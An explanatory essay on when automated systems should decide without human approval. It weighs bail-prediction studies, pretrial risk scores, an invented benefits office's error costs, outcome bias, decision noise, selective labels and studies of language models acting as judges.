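# When AI Should Decide Without Human Intervention: Human Error Against Machine Decisions That Cannot Be Explained

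## What it means to let a machine decide alone

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that officials and professionals once made, such as who is released before trial, who gets a loan or a benefit, and which patients need treatment. Some of these systems only advise, while others decide alone, meaning that their decisions take effect before any person has approved them. The argument for allowing this is that people make biased and inconsistent errors and some machines make fewer. The objection is that nobody, including the builders, can fully explain why some of those machines decide as they do.

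Bail decisions show both sides of the problem. After an arrest, an American judge must decide whether to release the defendant or keep him in jail until trial, based on a prediction of what he would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with the forecasts of a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules that someone wrote. In one simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate. Violent crime also fell, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The study did not test the model in a working court, and the records held no outcomes for defendants whom judges had jailed, so the team had to estimate part of the result. Still, the finding fits a long record of statistical rules matching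 or beating expert judgement.

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can give reasons, such as that he missed a court date last year and has no fixed address. She may be wrong, and the reasons she gives may not be her real ones, but his lawyer can dispute them. If a model makes the decision, the lawyer gets only a number. Across thousands of defendants, that number may well be a better guide than a judge's decision, but it gives the lawyer no reasons to dispute in this case. People disagree about whether to demand reasons from a machine when judges' own reasons are so unreliable.

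### From a prediction to a decision

The model in the bail study produces a prediction, an estimate of how likely something is, but releasing or detaining a person is a decision. Turning one into the other requires a rule, and the simplest is a threshold. In an invented example, a model estimates that a defendant has a 15% chance of missing court. A court that releases everyone below 20% would release him, while a court with a 10% threshold would detain him based on the same prediction.

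Using real data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the same predictions could be used to achieve either the 24.7% cut in crime or a cut in jailing of up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Choosing between these policies requires a judgement about how much jailing is justified to prevent a given amount of crime, and someone has to make that judgement because the predictions don't include it.

Some American courts already separate, on paper, a defendant's risk score from the rule that links it to a decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool for defendants awaiting trial, supported by an initiative called Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each defendant gets a score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a violent offence. A separate document, APPR's *Guide to the Release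 Conditions Matrix*, describes a grid that local policymakers, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, draw up to match scores to levels of supervision. A score alone is not a recommendation to release or detain. The grid is used only after a judge has decided to release the defendant, and it does not include detention.

Local policy shapes every point of such a grid. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a violence flag raises a defendant's risk level by one, and the city decides how large that increase is. APPR also notes that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter conditions anyway. APPR wants few such exceptions, since too many would overwhelm the rule.

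### Where the person stands

The running example is an invented benefits office that receives 10,000 applications a year, 3,000 of them from eligible people, and is considering a machine that would grant or refuse them. Its staff could take any of three roles, usually named by their relation to the "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and acts on it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the common meanings: a person in the loop is directly involved, a person on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a person off or out of the loop takes no part.

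| The person's role | Usual name | In the invented benefits office | Does the machine decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each case | In the loop | An officer sees the file and the machine's output before the letter goes out, and can change the result | No |
| Supervises and steps in | On the loop | Letters go out automatically; an officer watches and can stop or reverse one | Yes, unless the officer steps in first |
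| Has no part in the single case | Out of the loop | Letters go out and nobody looks at the file | Yes |

In human review, a person approves each case and has the power to change the decision. An audit checks a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. An office can run audits under any of these arrangements, but a machine whose decisions are only audited is still deciding alone.

These names can make the person's role sound larger than it is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by what the person's input can change. Its example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the start, asking about timing and stops along the way. The paper classes the accept-or-reject version as "trivial monitoring" because the driver can only halt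 the process. A benefits officer whose screen has only "confirm" and "cancel" buttons is in much the same position.

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on armed robots, counted some weapons with a human supervisor as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. In an office, lack of time alone can limit supervision that much. One officer reviewing all 10,000 applications over 250 working days would face 40 a day, or 12 minutes each with no breaks. Whether 12 minutes is enough for a review depends on what a file contains. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats, thought that involving a person in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable.

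### What people choose even when the machine decides alone

People still have a part in the outcome when a machine decides each case alone. In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene described this in terms of responsibility, saying that a person either makes each decision or specifically delegates it to the machine. His example was a walking robot, whose operator has decided to let it choose where each foot lands. Greene expected problems with more flexible machines, because it is hard to delegate anything to them without delegating everything. A program that grants or refuses applications has a much wider mandate if it also reads letters, asks for documents and writes to applicants, and perhaps nobody has spelled out much of that mandate.

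People choose the goal first, and a score's label often makes that choice look more obvious than it is. In the PSA, "failure to appear" means a missed hearing that led the court to issue a warrant or take similar action, and a "new arrest" includes an arrest by citation or summons. Different definitions would produce different scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn that judges may care about violent crime in particular, or about racial inequity, while the algorithm predicts something else.

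People also choose the data. If the invented benefits office builds its machine on past officers' decisions, the machine will learn whom officers approved, including their mistakes. If it uses files that specialists have carefully rechecked, the machine will learn something closer to who was eligible. The office would also set the threshold for how sure the machine must be before it refuses a claim.

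The choices made while building a system get less attention than a last-minute rescue. In 1983 Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not authorise retaliation. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the story and points out that the people who built the system and selected its data could have prevented the error long before. It also cautions against relying on a single case, because nobody knows how often warning systems correctly raised no alarm.

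### Secrecy, lack of training, complexity

People call a system a "black box" for three different reasons, which the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, restates them. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency conceals how its system works. The second is lack of training, since most applicants and judges cannot read program code. The third is complexity. The mathematics of machine learning does not match the way people reason, so even experts cannot follow how the system works.

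A system is opaque in the strict sense if no person can follow how it gets from input to decision, even with full access to it. Only this kind of complexity makes the hard case, because a court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for a reader's lack of training. An agency that hides a simple points table behind a trade secret does not face the dilemma of the bail example, since it could publish the table.

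Agencies may also overstate the conflict between accuracy and explanation. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats an agency that uses an algorithm as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others but may have interests of its own, such as avoiding blame. By choosing its algorithm, the agency also chooses how opaque its decisions will be. Opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and an agency can often disclose useful information even when the model itself cannot be explained. People who are told that a system is too complex to explain should therefore ask how much less accurate a simpler one would be. Sometimes the difference will be very small, and the agency could use the simpler system with little loss of accuracy.

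### How the systems reach an output

A scoring model turns facts about a case into a number. With the PSA, a person can work out that number by hand. Its score for the risk of missing court uses four facts: a pending charge at the time of arrest, a prior conviction, a failure to appear in the past two years, and an older failure to appear. Each fact adds points, and a table converts the total to a scale of 1 to 6. A defendant with a high score can see which facts raised it.

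An opaque scoring model does the same job in a different way. Its builders start with many past cases whose outcomes are known, and a program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the model until its estimates come close to those outcomes. The model may use hundreds of facts and combinations of them. For example, a missed hearing might raise the score steeply for a 19-year-old with no job but hardly at all for a 50-year-old with two children. When a model uses enough of these combinations, no single number inside it stands for "missed a hearing".

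A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers in words and can state reasons for its answers. It splits the text it receives into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers and runs these through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the invented benefits office used such a model, the model would write the refusal letters, including the reasons in them, one piece at a time. An applicant would get sentences instead of a bare score, but the sentences might not match what produced the refusal.

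According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), current language models contain hundreds of billions or trillions of internal numbers, and even full access to them may not reveal what caused a particular output. An engineer with those numbers and an applicant's file could repeat every step of the calculation, reach the same refusal with any random choices fixed, and still not know whether the applicant's income, her address or a phrase in her letter determined the result. To be useful to the applicant, an explanation has to identify the few facts that made the difference and tie them to a standard she can contest.

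### Bias and noise

Bias is error that leans in one direction, on average or against one group. A bathroom scale that shows everyone as two kilos too heavy is biased. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions about similar cases, either between people or by the same person on different days. Two teachers who give the same essay a B and a D are noisy, and so is a teacher who gives lower marks on Friday afternoons. The economist Mullainathan, a co-author of the bail study, says that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and that the same judge varies from day to day.

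Bias and noise need different tests. Suppose officers in the invented benefits office wrongly refuse 300 eligible people and wrongly approve 300 ineligible ones. They have approved 3,000 applications, exactly the right number, but made 600 errors. If they had instead refused 600 eligible people and approved nobody wrongly, they would also have made 600 errors, but all of them would be wrongful refusals. Neither the number of approvals nor the number of errors measures noise. To measure it, the office would have to give the same files to two officers separately and count how often they disagree.

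A fixed scoring model easily passes that test because it always gives the same file the same score. A language model may not, because its choice of words can be partly random. But consistency does not remove bias, and a biased machine will apply the same bias to every similar file.

Anyone choosing between the officer and the machine therefore has to define a good decision before comparing their errors, and then look for failures that the averages hide. They next have to decide how useful the available explanations are, what the office owes the applicant, and which role a person should keep. The technical conditions and a staged handover follow from those answers.

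## Stating what would count as a good decision

### Why a good decision can end badly

A decision can be good and still end badly, because whoever makes it has to act before knowing the outcome. For example, suppose chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If his doctor decides to operate and the man dies, the decision was no worse than if he had lived, because the doctor knew the same facts, including the 8% risk, either way.

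Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave this case and others like it to 20 students and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The doctor's average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in the outcome, the successful version got the higher rating in 44.3% and the failed version in 9.3%. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no had all shown the bias.

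The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey told 111 students to imagine a fellow student drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, because it suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. The student who lost and switched had therefore decided better than the one who won and switched. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became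 more willing to let the student decide for them and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. An office that hands cases to a machine after a lucky month, or takes them back after one notorious error, may be making the same mistake.

Some of these samples were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found the effect.

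Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, instead judge a decision by whether the decider made sound use of what was known at the time. Ward Edwards, a decision analyst whom Baron and Hershey quote, compared every real decision to a bet, which people should judge by the stakes and the odds. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advises staff who review cases that, before commenting on a decision, they should consider what information was available. This test does not excuse avoidable ignorance, so an officer who never opened the file cannot defend a refusal by saying she did not know what was in it.

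### From the single case to the policy

Outcomes become informative when there are many. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows nothing about a deck can learn its mix by drawing cards, but only over a series of similar decisions. A hospital can learn almost nothing from one death after a bypass operation about whether 8% was the right figure. After 1,000 operations, it should expect about 80 deaths. If it counts 160, either the figure is wrong or its patients are sicker than those in the original data, and a doctor who keeps quoting 8% is now deciding badly.

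The same change happens in a benefits office. An officer who refuses an eligible man because his employer reported the wrong salary may have made a good decision given the information she had. A manager who learns that the office refuses hundreds of eligible people every year and leaves its procedures unchanged has made a different decision, because he is responsible for the policy and knew its error rate.

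With an opaque system, people can judge almost nothing this way except the policy of using it. They can't check whether the system made sound use of the facts in one applicant's file, but they can check whether the office had good grounds for letting it decide such cases, such as tests on similar files and a known error rate. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) recommends treating such systems as interventions instead of isolated prediction tasks. For the office, that would mean comparing what happens to applicants under the machine and under the officers, including how many give up before finishing the form.

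### Putting a cost on each error

From here on, the invented benefits office has 3,000 eligible applicants and 7,000 ineligible ones. Its officers wrongly refuse 600 of the eligible applicants and wrongly approve 700 of the ineligible ones. On the same applications, the machine would wrongly refuse 420 and wrongly approve 840.

| Invented benefits office, per year | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
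| Wrongful refusals | 600 | 420 |
| Wrongful grants | 700 | 840 |
| All errors | 1,300 | 1,260 |
| Total cost if a refusal costs 5 and a grant 1 | 3,700 | 2,940 |
| Total cost if a refusal costs 1 and a grant 5 | 4,100 | 4,620 |

The machine makes 40 fewer errors, but that count gives wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equal weight, which few people would do. A family that the office wrongly refuses may lose its home, while a wrongful grant costs public money and may leave the recipient with a debt to repay. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, the officers' errors have a weighted total of 5 × 600 + 700 = 3,700 and the machine's have 5 × 420 + 840 = 2,940, so the machine does much better. If the weights are reversed, the officers do better, with a total of 4,100 against the machine's 4,620.

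Compared with the officers, the machine makes 180 fewer wrongful refusals and 140 more wrongful grants. These differences balance if a wrongful refusal is 140/180, or about 0.78, times as bad as a wrongful grant. On these figures, anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than that should prefer the machine, and anyone who thinks it is less bad should prefer the officers.

Data cannot settle which weights are right, just as it cannot settle the choice between less crime and less jailing, so the office, or whoever sets its policy, should set the weights before seeing the comparison. Otherwise, managers who already want the machine can pick a ratio above 0.78, and managers who don't can pick one below it. The office or policymaker should also say whose losses are being counted. The machine would approve 3,420 applications and the officers 3,100, and a finance department might object to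 the 320 extra awards without noticing that 180 of them go to people entitled to the money.

The weights also determine how likely an applicant must be to be eligible before the machine should grant the application. If wrongly refusing has a weight of 5 and wrongly granting has a weight of 1, granting does less harm on average whenever the estimated chance of eligibility is above one in six. If the weights are reversed, that chance has to be above five in six. A machine set up for one policy will do badly under the other, so the 4,620 in the table applies only to this machine at its present threshold. With a stricter threshold it might do better than the officers, although the office could tell its officers to be stricter too.

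### Accurate about the wrong thing

Careful weighting does not help if the system predicts something other than what the office cares about. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. It also reported that correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

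The algorithm predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and sick patients who had received little spending looked healthy to the algorithm. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, says that the algorithm predicted costs accurately and that the software covered 70 million patients a year. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by checking the scores against a measure of illness.

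The invented benefits office could make the same mistake with appeals. Suppose it counts a refusal as correct unless the applicant appeals and wins. If only 150 of the 600 wrongly refused people do so, the office will record 150 wrongful refusals, and a machine trained on those records will learn to treat the other 450 as correct. Officers can also pursue a stand-in for good decisions, for example when their managers reward them for clearing the queue. A mismatch between what is measured and what people are trying to achieve can also make them look worse than they are. The judges in the bail study, for example, may have had aims beyond the outcome that the model predicted.

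A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives examples from unemployment and pneumonia. If an employment service stops helping people with a high predicted risk of staying jobless, more of them will stay jobless, and the prediction will look accurate. If a hospital gives less care to pneumonia patients with a low predicted risk, some will get worse because of the prediction. In both cases, the recorded outcomes combine what would have happened anyway with the effects of what the institution did.

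### The case against deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to making decisions about people by using machine learning to predict what they will do or undergo. They call this practice "predictive optimization". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Vendors present such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue that a recurring set of flaws cancels those benefits and that technical fixes are hard to find. They would treat every such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. The 2024 version of the paper, based on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, concludes that predictive optimization fails by the standards used to justify it. Their newsletter article *AI cannot predict the future* turns seven critiques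 into 27 questions for developers and campaigners to ask about a system.

The hypothetical benefits machine does not meet the definition as long as it is used to decide whether people are eligible now. It would meet the definition if the office began using it to refuse people who seemed likely to find work within a month. Bail decisions meet it because they inherently depend on predicting what a defendant will do.

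Without the machine, judges would still have to predict, so much of the critique applies to them too. If defendants' behaviour is hard for a machine to predict, it is also hard for a judge. Judges and officers also rely on poor signals, such as taking a confident manner as a sign of honesty. Knowing who is likely to miss court is not enough, for a judge or a machine, to choose between jail, a reminder and a bus fare. A judge has some advantage here because she can ask the defendant why he missed his last hearing.

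Other objections weigh more heavily against machines. Efficiency is one of the main reasons for buying a system, so a developer who promises savings has to include the cost of staff to hear complaints and correct mistakes. Another objection is that a machine's rule may take effect without any debate. People can argue about a legislature's eligibility rule beforehand, but a learning program derives its rule by optimizing for one narrow goal. An officer's private rules of thumb also go undebated, but they affect only her own cases.

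It is reasonable to presume that a new system is illegitimate until its sellers produce evidence, but less reasonable to use that presumption to leave the existing arrangement unexamined. If the invented office cannot show that its officers pursue the right target either, keeping them is also a choice that needs defending, and it harms 600 eligible people a year.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

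The examples so far assume that someone could, with enough effort, find out who was eligible or ill. Many court judgments cannot be checked this way, so it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be "better than a judge".

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar questions. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Students in the earlier experiment decided much as the model did, and changing the model's instructions did not make it act more like a judge.

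Their follow-up gave GPT-5 a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. That study had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. In the Wyoming version, a firm rule told judges to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, a looser standard pointed to the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also reached 100%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout reached only 50%, so the result depends heavily on the model.

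The judges probably weren't deciding at random, although their 52% is close to what chance would produce. According to a French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, every judge followed the law in two of the eight versions of the case. In a 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann say that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Those judges may have been looking for a fair result, which a standard gives them some room to do, or they may have misread the law. With 61 judges spread over eight versions, each version had too few judges to tell. A useful further test would be whether different judges depart from the law in the same cases, for reasons they would be willing to apply to everyone.

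In an April 2026 lecture, Posner noted that law students apply rules as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges (summarised in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). This is a fair challenge for hard cases, but in routine ones a litigant might well prefer a rigid student to a judge who gets the applicable law wrong.

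Other studies use agreement with people as the measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences proposed by language models with the average sentence that human judges gave. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, and its measure rewards sentences with little random variation. If three judges gave 2, 4 and 9 years, for example, a model that proposed the average of 5 years would score perfectly, even if the right sentence was 2.

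Agreement among machines is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. Their agreement with one another on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the human graders reached only 0.09. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus, between 0.16 and 0.33. The models shared a pattern of grading that the people did not. The human consensus is itself an unreliable standard for judging the models, though, because the people hardly agreed with one another.

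Polished writing can hide poor legal reasoning until experts read it closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning, and one comment from the human examiners was that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may do better. Still, writing a full judgment is a much broader task than choosing between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska, so a perfect score on that choice is little evidence that a model can write a good judgment.

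For some legal questions, the right answer depends partly on what people think. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, and Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes a study of whether chatbots answer such questions as people do. The chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others. A machine whose answers differed from everyone's idea of reasonable conduct would fail at this task, even if its answers were consistent.

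The invented benefits office faces both kinds of question. It can count errors in judging whether an applicant's income was below the limit, because that question has a right answer, but there may be no right answer to whether she made reasonable efforts to find work. Before the office claims that a machine decides such cases better, it has to say whether "better" means closer to the written rule, closer to what its most experienced officers would decide, or something else.

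### A fair hearing and equal treatment

Suppose an officer refuses an application without reading it, and the applicant turns out to be ineligible. The outcome is correct, but most people would say the office had treated her badly. On this view, a good decision includes a fair hearing, in which she can learn what counts against her and respond to it in front of someone who can change the result. It also includes consistent treatment, so a neighbour with the same income and rent gets the same answer.

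One argument for a hearing is that it catches mistakes, such as the wrong salary in an employer's letter. If that were the only argument, a machine that made fewer mistakes without hearings would be just as good. The other argument is that people have a claim to take part in decisions about their own lives, whatever the effect on accuracy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related point about courts, arguing that fluent text from a language model does not amount to a legitimate act of legal interpretation. Posner takes a similar view of very close cases, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

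Machines are often more consistent than people, but consistency can conflict with the other criteria for a good decision. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* notes that the fairness people want from a judge has several parts, some of which conflict. An officer who bends a deadline for a grieving applicant has listened to him, but she has also treated him better than someone who missed the same deadline and was too embarrassed to say why. The office can reduce the conflict by adding an exception for bereavement to the rule, though it won't foresee every such case.

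The calculation can also include the harm of being refused without a hearing. If a wrongful refusal counts as 5 points of harm and a wrongful grant as 1, the invented machine's errors do 760 points less harm a year than the officers' errors, and it refuses 6,580 people. If the officers hear everyone before refusing and the machine hears nobody, the machine's advantage disappears once losing the hearing harms each refused person by more than about 0.12 points. People who regard a hearing as a right will reject this calculation, and for them no error rate would justify letting the machine refuse someone unheard. They could still accept a machine that grants applications by itself but leaves every refusal to an officer.

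## Comparing human and machine errors on the same cases

### How much people disagree

Once an office has settled what counts as an error, it should measure how often its own staff make errors before it evaluates a machine. It probably knows how many applications it approves and how many refusals are appealed, but it is less likely to know how often two of its officers would decide the same application differently.

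For decisions that are amounts, such as a payment or a prison term, statisticians often square each error and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and it splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how far they typically fall from their own average.

Suppose five officers in the invented benefits office separately work out the monthly payment for one applicant, and the correct figure is $500. They arrive at $480, $520, $540, $560 and $600. Their average is $540, so the bias is $40. Their distances from that average are 60, 20, 0, 20 and 60. The squares of these distances average 1,600, so the noise, which is the square root of that average, is also $40. Measured from the correct figure, the errors are 20, 20, 40, 60 and 100, and their squares average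 3,200, which is the bias squared plus the noise squared (40² + 40²).

A machine that always gives $550 for this file has a bias of $50, no noise and a mean squared error of 2,500. It is more biased than the officers but has less total error. If a clearer worksheet halved the officers' noise to $20, however, their mean squared error would fall to 2,000, below the machine's. An office that measures only total error would miss this cheaper remedy.

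Squaring errors makes a $100 error count 25 times as much as a $20 one. Choosing to weight errors this way is a judgement about harm, as is choosing the weights for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants.

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answers by running a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, the staff who price policies, each set a premium. For every pair of underwriters, the team divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Premiums of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by $6,000, or about 55% of their $11,000 average. The executives had expected differences of around 10%, but the median was 55%.

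The book also draws on a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges agreed on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average term was 7 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by 3.8 years on average. Two sources contributed equally to the standard deviation of 3.4 years. Some judges were harsher across the board (2.4 years), and judges disagreed about which cases deserved harshness (also 2.4 years). The two combine as squares, and 2.4² + 2.4² is about 3.4². A chief judge could spot general harshness by comparing average sentences, but not disagreement about particular cases, because two judges with the same average can still treat the same defendant very differently.

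For yes-or-no decisions, the office can count disagreements instead. If two officers disagree on 16% of files, and each file has a right answer, one of them is wrong on each of those files. Their average error rate is therefore at least 8%, and higher if they are sometimes both wrong on the same file.

Ordinary records are a poorer guide to noise because different people decided different cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* examines half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges and proposes another warning sign, the predictability of a judge's decisions before the hearing. If they can be predicted very accurately, the hearings may have mattered little. Such a judge might have almost no noise, as would a judge who refused everyone.

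### Formulas against experts since 1954

Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical formulas long before machine learning. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Meehl, 1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime after prison. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

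*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By one of its counts, the formula did clearly better in 63 studies, the experts did clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Grove and Meehl suspected that the eight exceptions were due to chance and to the experts having more information than the formula.

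This record favours consistent rules but only weakly supports opaque ones. Many of the formulas that outperformed people were simple enough to work out on paper. Part of their advantage was that they always gave the same answer for the same facts, which a published points table also does.

Some modern scores also fail to beat people. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. This finding shows that using many variables doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it doesn't show that judges would match the tool, because the workers weren't judges.

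Kleinberg and colleagues doubt the older comparisons more generally, because most of them ignored missing outcomes. A study of hiring, for instance, might look only at the people the company hired. Nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done, and the formula and the manager are most likely to disagree about those candidates.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because a "label" in machine learning is the recorded outcome of a case. In an invented group of 100 defendants, the judge jails 30 and the model would also jail 30, but they choose different people.

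| Invented defendants | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 60, of whom 6 missed court | 10, outcome unknown |
| Model would jail | 10, of whom 4 missed court | 20, outcome unknown |

Ten of the 70 people the judge released missed court. The model would also release 70 people. Six of 60 would miss court, but the outcomes for the other 10 are unknown, so the total could be anywhere from 6 to 16. The model does better than the judge if fewer than four of those 10 would have missed court.

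The model's total depends on how the ten people the judge jailed would have behaved if released. If they behaved like released defendants with similar records, and one in ten of those missed court, the model's total would be 7, clearly better than the judge's. But the judge may have jailed them because of something missing from the records, such as a plan to leave the state, and then the true total could be well above 10.

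The same gap affects how a model learns. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe it as a difference between two probabilities. A court wants P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome Y, such as a new offence, given the recorded facts X. A model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a judge released the defendant. If judges never release people accused of a certain crime, the model has no examples of them and must extrapolate from other defendants.

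One proposed remedy is to trust experts where they are nearly unanimous. If the estimated chance that staff would investigate a report is below 5%, for example, the report enters the training data with "no need to investigate" as the correct answer. A test of this remedy used records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the reports that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed. Testing the model only on investigated cases did not reveal this fault.

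This may be a sensible way to build a model, but it can't show whether the model is better than the staff, because it assumes the staff are right wherever they agree. If they all share a prejudice, the model will learn it. De-Arteaga and colleagues left this risk for later work.

Disagreement among deciders, by contrast, helps fill the gap in the data. A hiring manager who usually rejects graduates of a certain college but hires a few when in a good mood creates a record of how such people perform. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* models this formally and finds that a machine trained on human decisions with enough noise can end up less biased than the people who made them. Removing the bias completely would take extreme conditions.

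Errors are easier to identify in the invented benefits office than in a court. Specialists can reopen a refused application and establish whether the applicant was eligible at the time, but nobody can establish what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Bail in New York, step by step

Kleinberg and colleagues used disagreement among judges to work around the missing outcomes. The 2017 working paper covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. The study's headline 24.7% cut in "crime" is therefore a cut in missed court dates, although the team checked other offences separately.

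The model was a set of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits such as "any previous missed hearing?". Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The model used the current charge, the criminal record and age, but not race. It was trained on one set of cases and tested on others. Judges had more information, including how the defendant behaved in court. They also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the model was compared with judges who had a simple tool.

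The model and the judges disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated most risky, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These outcomes are known because the defendants were free. The judges may still have seen the risk and accepted it, perhaps because they thought jail was too severe a way to prevent a missed hearing.

To test that possibility, the team compared strict and lenient judges. A defendant in New York gets whichever judge is sitting, so judges see a similar mix of cases within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The team sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants.

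Only about a third of the extra defendants whom the stricter judges jailed were among the riskiest 12% in the model's ranking. The rest came from across the range, including people whom the model rated as low risk. If the stricter judges had ranked defendants by risk as the model did and only used a lower risk threshold for jail, all of the extra detainees would have come from that 12%.

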